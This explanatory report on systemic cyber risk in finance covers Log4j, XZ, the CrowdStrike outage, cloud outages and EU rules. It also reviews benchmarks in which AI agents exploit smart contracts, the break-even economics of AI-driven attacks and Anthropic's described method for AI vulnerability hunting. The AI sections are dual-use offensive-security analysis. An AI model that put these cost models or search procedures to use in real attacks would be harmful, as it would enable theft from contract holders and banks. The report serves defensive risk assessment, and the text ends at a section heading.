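The shortage of readers has an economic cause. Suppose 1,000 firms use a component, a thorough security review of it costs €300,000, and the review would lower each firm's expected losses by €2,000. Together the firms would gain €2 million, almost seven times the cost. But a firm that paid for the whole review itself would lose €298,000. If all the firms split the bill, each would pay €300 and gain a net €1,700, but any one of them could save its €300 by leaving the others to pay.

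Economists call the benefit to the other 999 firms an externality, because the firm that pays doesn't take it into account. Aldasoro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to disclosure, since a firm that finds a flaw may also gain too little from telling others. They see this as a direct argument for authorities and firms to search shared code together. AI has since made such searches much cheaper, but in 2026 it has also left some maintainers with more reports than they can handle.

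A component is most worth inspecting when it is new, which is also when it has the fewest users who might pay for an inspection. The Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out that if somebody had discovered the Log4j flaw in 2019, every user would still have had to find and replace their copies. A review in 2013, before the feature had spread, would have avoided nearly all of that work.

### Ingredient lists, paid maintainers and a new law

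A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a product. A bank with complete lists could have searched them for Log4j on 10 December 2021 and known within minutes which products to deal with first. But the Cyber Safety Review Board consulted organisations that used such lists, and none had found Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers and were hard to process automatically.

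Better standards can fix those problems, but the lists have a more basic limit. They record what a product contains but not whether it is safe. In March 2024 an accurate list would have shown XZ 5.6.1 as the latest official release from its regular maintainers. The list would have been useful for finding affected machines the day after Freund's announcement.

The board also wanted companies to pay for the open-source projects they build on. It proposed a trial in which industry and government would list the most critical components, estimate what they cost to maintain and find the money. In February 2022, two technology companies had already put an initial $5 million into a project to find and fix flaws in 10,000 widely used components. That comes to $500 per component, far too little for an expert review of each, though the money would achieve more if the organisers concentrated it on the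 most important ones.

Funding would have helped Collin. A paid colleague might have cleared the backlog that the fake complainers exploited, and a second experienced reviewer might have questioned the new test files. But paying maintainers does not verify their identities or intentions, and a fund that supported XZ's maintainers in 2023 would have paid Jia Tan too.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) imposes duties on companies that sell software and connected devices, though only some of those duties apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page). Reports on severe security incidents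 follow a similar timetable. The duty also covers products already on sale, and flaws in third-party components once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected (NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* guidance). Manufacturers file the reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, and products that reach the market before then are exempt from the later rules unless someone substantially modifies them (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). The later rules require manufacturers to produce a software bill of materials, but it need cover only "top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly. Manufacturers do not have to publish it, although market authorities can ask to see it (*Software bill of materials (SBOM)*). Such a list for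 the modified OpenSSH could have omitted XZ, which OpenSSH used only through another component. A bank that wants the full list will have to ask for it in its contract.

The Act largely exempts volunteers. According to the European Commission, it covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties, such as keeping a documented cybersecurity policy. Not every project needs a steward, according to OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security. Stewards must start reporting exploited flaws on 11 December 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A hobby project like Collin's would probably have no duties at all. The exemption is reasonable, since legal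 obligations might have driven him to give up XZ sooner. But it leaves inspection to manufacturers, and each still has a reason to hope that another will do it.

The reporting duty now in force would have made little difference to Log4Shell, because people on Twitter were describing attacks before the official patch came out. It should be more useful when only one manufacturer has noticed an attack.

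Reporting also creates a risk, because it tells governments about flaws that have not been repaired. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried about a Chinese rule that requires makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of discovery, because the state could exploit them before a patch existed. The EU's rule is narrower, covering only flaws that attackers are already using. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it on to other countries.

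### What wide use shows

Users of Log4j had good reason to think that a competent organisation maintained it, but they were wrong if they also concluded that somebody had examined the 2013 feature for security. For eight years the mistake appears to have done them no harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no confirmed use of the exploit before the flaw became public on 9 December 2021, apart from two days of activity at the start of that month that looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration. Attackers seem to have neglected the code much as defenders did. The assumption that someone has checked widely used code therefore appeared to hold largely because of another assumption, that serious flaws take a lot of work to find.

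The XZ case also shows that a security review applies only to the version reviewed. A thorough review in 2021 would have provided no evidence about the February 2024 release. Wide use is decent evidence that a component works, because users complain when it doesn't. But to judge whether it is secure, a bank would need to know who reviewed which version and what they were looking for, and many volunteer projects have no such record.

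## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024: one supplier, many simultaneous failures

Log4j spread because programmers chose to build it into their products, and every user later had to find its own copies. A commercial supplier can often update its customers' machines directly, which lets it repair them all within hours or break them just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protected, and millions of them crashed and would not restart. No attacker was involved. Banks, airlines and hospitals failed on the same day because they had bought the same product, so the outage tests the assumption that separate firms fail independently.

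### A list one item too short

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows it includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing. Windows closes an ordinary program that fails and keeps running, but it halts the whole machine when code in the kernel tries to read memory that isn't there.

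CrowdStrike releases new versions of its Falcon program and, between releases, sends out small content files that describe attackers' latest techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code, so they did not go through some of the checks applied to the program itself. Microsoft's certification tests cover each new version with the content files current at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. Customers could hold back a new version while they tested it, but they still received new content files.

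CrowdStrike introduced the mistake in February 2024, when it added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new rules listed 21 items to compare, but the code supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch partly because every early rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. An automatic checker approved the file because it also assumed there would be 21 items. Falcon then read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A simple length check would have prevented this, much as it would have protected the invented payment program PayRead.

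### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that were switched off during that time were not affected. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, neither were machines running Linux or macOS, which do not use the file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were affected. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

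Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malware that also starts early, so an affected machine usually crashed again before it could fetch the corrected file. Somebody had to start the machine in a restricted mode, delete the bad file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type a 48-digit recovery key, and some firms kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

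If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours, roughly a year's work for a thousand people. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online on 24 July, compared with the week before. The figure was about 99% on 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use on 24 July was probably lower.

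Hospitals postponed operations and appointments, and some bank customers could not reach their accounts. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It took much longer to recover than its competitors because it had trouble matching crews to aircraft after its computers were running again.

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. It put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost about $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and airlines $0.9 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. These figures are rough because they come from a model, and selling insurance gives Parametrix an interest in a high estimate. But they leave out small firms, public bodies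 and most of the world outside the United States, so the full cost was probably higher. Delta alone claimed losses of $500 million, although it was suing CrowdStrike and so had a reason to estimate high.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Common-mode failure is hard to see from inside a single firm. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and the causes are unrelated. The chance that none fails is about 90.4%, that exactly one fails 9.1%, and that exactly two fail 0.4%. The chance that three or more fail in the same week is about 0.011%, or once every 169 years on average.

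Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from a component all ten share. Each week, the component has a 0.5% chance of failing and taking down every bank, and each bank has a separate 0.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. A bank's total risk is still about 1%, and its managers would see no difference in their own records. But all ten banks now fail together about once every 200 weeks, or a little under four years. Even if the shared component accounted for only a tenth of each bank's risk, it would bring all ten down about once every 1,000 weeks.

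Having more banks would not reduce the risk of simultaneous failure either. With 1,000 banks, the chance that 300 fail in the same week is practically zero if the causes are unrelated, but still one in 200 with the shared component. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve System economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for large groups of AI agents built on one model, and they treat a bad software update as the same kind of shock. Their parameters are illustrative, so the paper supports the logic of the example but does not estimate how often such a shock will happen.

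### The case against uniform software

Seven security specialists made this argument about Microsoft two decades earlier. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's reliance on Windows to a farm that grows a single crop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had recently spread very quickly. The paper attributed their speed to the uniformity of their targets, which let a worm's author expect the next computer to run the same software.

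Duplicating equipment protects a firm well against random faults, such as a worn-out disk, but helps little when every copy has the same flaw and an attack can reach them all. To guard against that, the firm needs equipment of different kinds, which is less likely to share a flaw.

The report appeared under the name of a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, and Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a security firm after co-writing it, as CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts. A reader can accept the report's point about shared flaws without accepting the view of Microsoft's business practices on which its recommendations partly depended.

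The CrowdStrike outage fits the argument only in part. CrowdStrike delivered the fault directly to each machine, so it did not spread from one to another. The company also had a far smaller market share than Microsoft. Its product was on fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers, but it could stop flights and operations because large organisations had installed it on the machines they most wanted to protect. Anyone using market share to look for dangerous uniformity would probably have missed it.

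Some diversity is possible without changing suppliers. In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of code in memory, so that an exploit written for one machine would be less likely to work on another, and Geer felt vindicated. But scrambling gives little protection against a supplier's own faulty update.

### The case for a large supplier

A small bank would probably do a poor job of running its own data centre and writing its own security software. Large technology companies can pay for specialists and defences that few of their customers could afford. The European Central Bank acknowledged this in its November 2026 work on AI and cyber risk, but warned that depending on a few providers, mostly outside the EU, creates shared points of failure (Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026)).

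Both claims can be true at once, as the example of the ten banks shows. Suppose the shared supplier becomes five times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance of failing each week. The table compares this case with the earlier arrangements and with one in which two suppliers, each as reliable as the original, serve five banks each.

| Arrangement | Each bank's weekly risk | Three or more fail together | All ten fail together |
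|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 1% | once in 8,800 weeks | practically never |
| One shared supplier | 1% | once in 200 weeks | once in 200 weeks |
| Two suppliers, five banks each | 1% | once in 100 weeks | once in 40,000 weeks |
| One shared supplier, five times as reliable | 0.6% | once in 1,000 weeks | once in 1,000 weeks |

Each bank can sensibly choose the more reliable supplier, because doing so cuts its own risk of failure from 1% to 0.6%. But these choices make the banking system as a whole more fragile, because three or more banks fail together almost nine times as often as they would with separate systems. The supplier would have to be about fifty times as reliable as the systems it replaced to bring that rate back to once in 8,800 weeks.

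Splitting the banks between two suppliers also has a drawback. Joint failures happen twice as often, although each affects half as many banks. The split is still worthwhile if ten banks failing together does much more than twice the harm of five. That seems likely for payments, since customers of a failed bank can sometimes use another one, but the split is a poor way to protect against theft. A bank that runs two security products has to maintain both, and a thief can search both for flaws and needs only one way in.

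### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Many banks now run their apps and keep their records in data centres owned by cloud providers, which rent out the computing power. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that recent outages at Microsoft and Google showed that financial firms need to avoid depending on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

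Google's outage on 20 October 2026 lasted six hours and eight minutes. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, summarises the company's investigation. One of Google's London sites had two power feeds, and engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs when an underground cable on feed A failed. The backup generators should have started, but the controllers detected voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open switch, and registered the supply as healthy. There were two controllers in case one broke, but both ran the same faulty logic and so failed in the same way, as Geer and colleagues would have expected.

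The batteries ran out at 7 a.m. and the power was back by 8.20, but the storage systems took until 11.13 to recover from the sudden shutdown. Customers moving their work to Google's other London sites overloaded some of them. Revolut's customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, and some customers of Lloyds and HSBC could not log in (ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*).

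Microsoft's outage began on 12 November 2026 and took down email and other office services worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The defect did no harm until maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak. As servers froze, the system passed their work to others, which then froze too. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to service (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026)).

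Some trading firms reported delays, and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses of about $7 billion (International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026)), while the rating agency Morningstar DBRS put insured losses at $300 million to $500 million. If both estimates are right, insurers will bear at most about 7% of the losses.

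Software faults also caused the main outages of 2025. On 20 October, a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses left the address of a major database service blank, causing disruption that lasted about 15 hours. On 18 November, Cloudflare distributed a file for recognising automated visitors to websites. The file exceeded a limit in the program that read it, and the program crashed on machines across Cloudflare's network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The error closely resembled CrowdStrike's, which had been widely reported sixteen months earlier.

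Financial Express cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since January 2020. The other 44 occurred from 2020 through 2025, an average of about seven a year. The rise may be real, or it could reflect more thorough counting.

### Fast updates and safe updates

Security specialists have long urged firms to install updates quickly, and the pressure to do so within hours has grown as AI shortens the time attackers need. CrowdStrike designed its content files for fast delivery because a description of a new attack is most useful on the day the attack appears. That speed also allowed a mistake to reach millions of machines in 78 minutes.

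The usual compromise is a staged rollout, in which the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. In an invented example, a security company protects 10 million machines, attackers with a new technique are taking over 1,000 of them an hour, and one update in 1,000 crashes every machine it reaches. Sending updates to everyone at once causes an average of 10,000 crashes per update. Sending them to 1% of machines and waiting an hour cuts the average to 100, but lets the attackers take over about 990 more machines. The delay is worthwhile unless a takeover does more than ten times as much harm as a crash. Waiting a whole day would let the attackers take over nearly 24,000 machines and prevent hardly any more crashes, because a fault like CrowdStrike's appears within minutes.

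These averages understate the case for releasing updates in stages, because without staging the crashes would all come at once. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage. It now sends new content to successively larger groups, pausing after each to collect data, and lets customers choose when and where to receive it. But each customer would prefer that others go first, and if too many wait, the early groups may no longer resemble the rest.

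A staged rollout would very probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, but it did not catch the Microsoft defect of November 2026. That defect came with a fix that Microsoft had rolled out gradually over several weeks from July, and which then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, a Microsoft executive explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft's load tests had used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which the problem was less severe. Even a three-month wait would not have revealed this defect, and no bank could delay an urgent security patch that long.

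A bank can make failure easier to survive by running a second security product on the machines it needs for payments, or by keeping some of them on a slower update schedule behind stricter network controls. Both measures cost money, and machines that update later stay exposed to attack for longer. The measures make most sense for the few services that must not all stop together.

### Separate firms with the same suppliers

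Much of what goes wrong at banks still fits the assumption that failures are separate. About a fifth of major incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 originated with outside providers, according to ECB data reported by Portfolio. Sweden's financial regulator linked 48.7% of serious IT incidents at financial firms to outside suppliers over a similar period (Realtid's *FI* (2026)). These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two authorities cover different firms and an incident can be linked to a supplier without starting there. Malicious acts caused only a small share of the incidents in both datasets.

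Most of the thousands of IT suppliers in Sweden's financial sector serve only a few firms each, so an incident at a supplier need not affect many banks. But about one in ten has at least 50 contracts spread over more than 20 firms, and a failure at one of those could resemble the example of the ten banks. The harm would also extend beyond customers. Oakes, a Bank of England policymaker, has warned that an outage could disrupt payment and settlement systems and leave firms unable to deliver collateral, the assets they pledge against their debts. Healthy firms could then run short of cash, as banks B and C did when A stopped paying.

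A record of isolated incidents is weaker evidence that banks fail independently than it may seem. In the example where all ten banks fail together once in 200 weeks, a supervisor who watched them for two years would have a 59% chance of seeing no joint failure. Separate ownership, buildings and staff are no better as evidence. Before a bank treats its failures as independent of other banks', it needs to trace which suppliers they share. It also needs to check this for its own backup, which may run in the same cloud as the main system.

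## Smart contracts: what AI-written attacks earn and cost

Banks assume that attacking most targets would cost thieves more than they could steal. Researchers have tested that assumption most directly on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, because there they can measure both the cost of an attack and its proceeds in dollars.

### Programs that hold the money

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, and a smart contract is a program stored in that record. Suppose a smart contract offers loans. Anna sends it $1,500 worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, as security, and it lends her $1,000. When she repays the loan, it returns her ether. Every computer on the network runs the same code, and no person approves the transactions. If the programmer forgot to make the contract check for repayment, Anna could withdraw her ether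 without repaying the $1,000, and the network would process her request like any other.

At Bangladesh Bank, a sanctions check and a misspelled name stopped most of the money, but with the loan contract, no bank can query a payment and no court can make the program reverse it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that losses are often instant and irreversible, unlike those from many other software bugs. Services built from such contracts, known as decentralised finance or DeFi, handled about $130 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*.

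Flawed smart contracts also often can't be repaired. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past thefts from smart contracts. In 388 of them, the contract had no mechanism for replacing its code. A flaw in such a contract remains exploitable until somebody takes the money out.

### Replaying past thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the researchers copied the pre-theft state of the blockchain to an isolated machine, where an AI agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program that used it to take money. An attempt succeeded only if running the program increased the agent's balance. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405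 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Those thefts were public, so the models might have read about them in training. The researchers therefore separately counted the 34 thefts that took place after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reproduced 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best result had been 2% of the thefts and about $5,000. Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the success rate is a better guide to what the models could do.

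*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that newer models did better in a rerun of the study with 12 thefts from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount taken had doubled every 1.3 months in the original study, and in the rerun it doubled every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. Twelve cases is a small sample, and because Mythos Preview exploited every contract, the test has little room to measure improvement in later models.

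Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test in June. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 contracts at an average cost of $2.39 each, or about $480 in total. But the researchers had told it the type of flaw and the function that contained it, and many of the original thefts were old enough to appear in its training data. GPT-5.5 was less successful at repairing the contracts. Its patches blocked the attack in 48% of the cases where a patch was possible, but about half of those patches also broke legitimate transactions.

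Replays can also overstate a model's ability if it can look up the original attack. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, the investment firm a16z crypto describes giving GPT-5.4 twenty thefts that involved manipulated prices. The model reproduced ten, but it had looked up the real thief's transaction in later blockchain records. When the testers cut off those records, it reproduced two. With guidance drawn from the same past attacks, it reproduced fourteen. In the failed cases, it found the flaw but could not turn it into a profitable theft. Huang, Jiang and colleagues withheld the attack records from the start, so their result does not have this particular weakness.

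### Searching where nobody knows of a flaw

All these replays use contracts that somebody has already robbed, so they cannot show whether attacks would be profitable. A real thief would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to have no exploitable flaws.

Xiao and colleagues measured that cost in October 2025. They started with 9.4 million contracts recently placed on one blockchain and kept those that issued a traded token, had published their code and had at least $1,000 available in the markets for that token. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. GPT-5 examined each one once, in simulation, at a total cost of $3,476. It found two zero-days, together worth $3,694. Sonnet 4.5 also found two.

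One flaw came from a missing word that would have made a function read-only. The developers did not answer the researchers' messages, and an anonymous volunteer eventually moved the money to safety. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in that contract, a real attacker found it too and took about $1,000.

### When an attack pays

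An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost:

p × G > C

Here p is the chance that an attempt on one target succeeds, G is the gain if it does, and C is the cost of the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile only if G is at least C / p.

In the October scan, each attempt cost $1.22 and two of the 2,849 attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $1,738. The average theft yielded $1,847, leaving a profit of $109, which would not have paid for much of an engineer's time. Two successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could easily be several times higher or lower.

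The table applies the same success rate to other costs. The $5,000 is an assumed price for a few days of a specialist's work.

| Cost of examining one contract | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | $7.1 million |
| $1.22 | $1,738 |
| $0.12 | $174 |

A specialist would find more flaws than GPT-5 did, but even at ten times GPT-5's success rate, the specialist's break-even gain would be about $710,000. The last row shows that if AI cost a tenth as much, its break-even gain would fall from $1,738 to $174. The researchers had excluded 20,651 contracts with published code because less than $1,000 was available in their markets. Few of those would have been worth scanning at the higher figure, but many could be at the lower one. Alternatively, with the cheaper AI, an attacker could keep looking for thefts of about $1,850 and make money with only one success in 15,000 contracts.

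A fall of that size is realistic. In the June test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, took $44.7 million at a cost of $0.37 per contract. That was 78% of what GPT-5.5 took, at 15% of the price. Models also became more efficient. Of the four Claude models that Xiao and colleagues compared, the newest used about 70% less text per successful exploit than the oldest, released about six months earlier. At that rate, costs would fall tenfold in about a year, although this measure excludes the failed searches that made up most of the scan's cost.

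### The defender's side of the calculation

Defenders can run the same scans, but they usually earn less from them. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, modelled a case where one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that their agent might exploit. Scanning became profitable for attackers once a theft was worth $6,000, but for defenders only once it was worth $60,000. A thief takes all the money at risk, while a defender who reports the flaw receives a reward. A reward of one-tenth of that money would produce exactly this gap. Faster detection also raised the chance of success, from 6–21% for a scanner that took a week to 86–89% for one that detected flaws at once.

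A mathematical model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a condition under which attackers stop searching altogether. They give up when

m × μ > v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate of repair, v is the value of the target to the attacker, r is the productivity of the attacker's search, and c is its cost. If c falls to a tenth, the defender must find flaws ten times as fast, repair them ten times as fast, or do both about 3.2 times as fast. A contract that nobody can change, pause or empty has a repair rate of zero, so no amount of searching by its defenders would satisfy the condition.

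The other option is to make each attack more expensive. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) observes that audits once helped with this, because defenders often put more expert effort into a contract than an attacker could justify. It proposes spreading each contract over several addresses, so that an AI agent has to work out which pieces belong together. On 387 contracts with known flaws, this cut the share in which agents identified the cause from 23.5% to 6.6%. If successful thefts fell in proportion, an attacker would need about 3.6 times the gain to break even, which would offset only part of the tenfold fall in cost described above. Splitting contracts up also slows outside researchers who look for flaws to report them.

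### Thefts in 2026

In January 2026 a thief took $26 million from Truebit, a DeFi service, by exploiting a flaw that had been in its contract since launch almost five years earlier. Truebit had once held about $140 million, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026). After a run of thefts from old contracts, observers speculated that somebody was using AI to search forgotten code, but nobody has established this. Anthropic's rerun included Truebit among its 12 cases, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce the theft. The other models' failure is some evidence that the January attack was not fully automated, though a skilled thief could still have had help from one of them.

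Two thefts in April took a combined total of almost $600 million. Investigators widely attribute them to groups linked to North Korea, and an investigator at the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs told Bloomberg that AI had very probably helped. This remains a suspicion, because investigators infer the use of AI from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target was to identify, and a capable human team could produce the same signs. Investors also withdrew some $9 billion in two days from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder money, although nobody had attacked the service itself.

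Faulty code is only one way to lose money held in smart contracts. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* reports that KelpDAO lost $292 million because of how its operators had configured the connection between blockchains, and that auditors later found no bug in its contract code. SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, so its success rates are weak evidence about those attacks.

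### What is different about a bank

A theft can occasionally be reversed even on a blockchain. On 30 August 2026 an attacker borrowed $120.4 million from the lending service Tectonic against overvalued collateral. The operators of its blockchain, Cronos, stopped the network and restored the records from before the attack. This undid all but $9.19 million of the theft (The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback*, 2026), but it also erased nearly two hours of other users' transactions. Cronos could do this because it has only 33 validators, the operators who approve new entries, all serving by invitation (Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*).

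A week later, hackers took $320 million in bitcoin from Liquid Network. They returned most of it after a public negotiation and kept about $47 million as a "reward" (Greig, 2026, *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*). Some people blamed AI because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the theft, but Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* gives no evidence beyond the timing.

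Banks routinely stop and recover payments. In November 2026, attackers used an outside provider's platform to take about $133 million, by one estimate, from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's own account. The bank said that some of the money was blocked and that it was still trying to recover more, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November*.

Bank thieves also have to get the money out, and they lose much of it on the way. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank kept only about 7% of the sum they tried to transfer. Cryptocurrency makes this step easier but does not remove it. The companies that issue the dollar-linked tokens USDC and USDT can freeze them, while nobody can freeze ether or Monero. In a suspected $106 million theft in November, the attacker began exchanging freezable tokens for ones that cannot be frozen within a day of the theft (The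 Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026)).

The SCONE-bench agents could read their targets' code in full, but most of a bank's own code is private. This privacy only partly protects banks, because they use many open-source components and AI agents are getting better at analysing programs without the source. An attacker must also get through a company network before reaching anything valuable. The $1.22 cost of a contract scan doesn't cover that step, whose cost the UK AI Security Institute has measured in simulations.

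### Small targets

Because of these obstacles, the break-even rule for attacks on banks needs another factor, s, the share of the stolen money that thieves manage to keep. An attack pays when p × s × G > C. Suppose an attempt needs $500,000 of specialist work, has a one-in-five chance of success, and lets the thieves keep a tenth of what they steal. They would have to steal $25 million to break even, which in many cases is more than they could hope to get from a small savings bank. If AI cut the cost to $50,000, $2.5 million would be enough. The rule covers only attackers who want money, so it doesn't apply to a state that wants to disrupt payments.

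In October 2025, attacks on small smart contracts with published code already earned $109 more per theft than they cost, so it was no longer safe to assume that such attacks would lose money. We can't conclude from these figures that robbing a small bank is now profitable, because nobody has measured p and s for banks in the same way. But a bank that has relied on being too small to be worth robbing should expect that protection to weaken as attacks become cheaper, unless it makes attacks less likely to succeed or stolen money harder to keep.

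## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: AI that finds long-hidden flaws

GPT-5 found its two zero-days in small contracts that few people had examined. Operating systems and web browsers are a harder test because specialists have searched them for decades, and banks have assumed that any serious flaws left would be hard to find. On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe flaws in such software. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

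### Reading, guessing and testing

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. In almost every case, the model then worked without human help.

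In PayRead, the invented payment program, the agent might read the file that handles payment references, notice the missing length check and guess that an overlong reference would cause trouble. To test the guess, it would write a payment file with a 200-character reference, run PayRead on it and see the program crash. A checking tool would confirm that PayRead wrote outside its allotted memory, and the agent would write a report with the steps to reproduce the crash. If PayRead instead handled the file correctly, the agent would drop the guess and try another.

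A large program can have thousands of files, so the team first had the model rate each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only lists fixed values would get a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet might get a 5. The team then assigned agents to different files so that they would not all report the same flaw, starting with the highest-rated files. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

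Programmers already had an automated method called fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. Fuzzing would soon find PayRead's missing length check. But suppose PayRead mishandled only those files in which two four-byte codes each had one exact value. A fuzzer trying random values would almost certainly never hit on both, but someone reading the code would see them there. Modern fuzzers do much better than random guessing because they keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further, but they can still miss flaws that depend on unusual combinations.

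FFmpeg, a component that nearly every major video service uses, had such a flaw. A programmer made a mistake in 2003, and rearranging the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. It appears only when one frame of video has tens of thousands of separate sections, while ordinary video has a handful. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz programs like FFmpeg, yet neither fuzzers nor human reviewers caught the vulnerability in sixteen years. Mythos Preview found it, although Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

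A human expert also reads code for its meaning, but slowly. If a program has 5,000 files and an expert needs two hours for each, reading them all takes about six years of working time. Many copies of an AI agent can read different files at once, including dull ones that a person might skip.

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can report a flaw that doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors like PayRead's partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. All 112 bugs they found in the Firefox browser with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. No such tool can confirm a mistake in a bank's rules about who may approve a payment, because the program keeps running normally while it does the wrong thing. The April results are therefore weaker evidence about such flaws.

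### Flaws up to 27 years old

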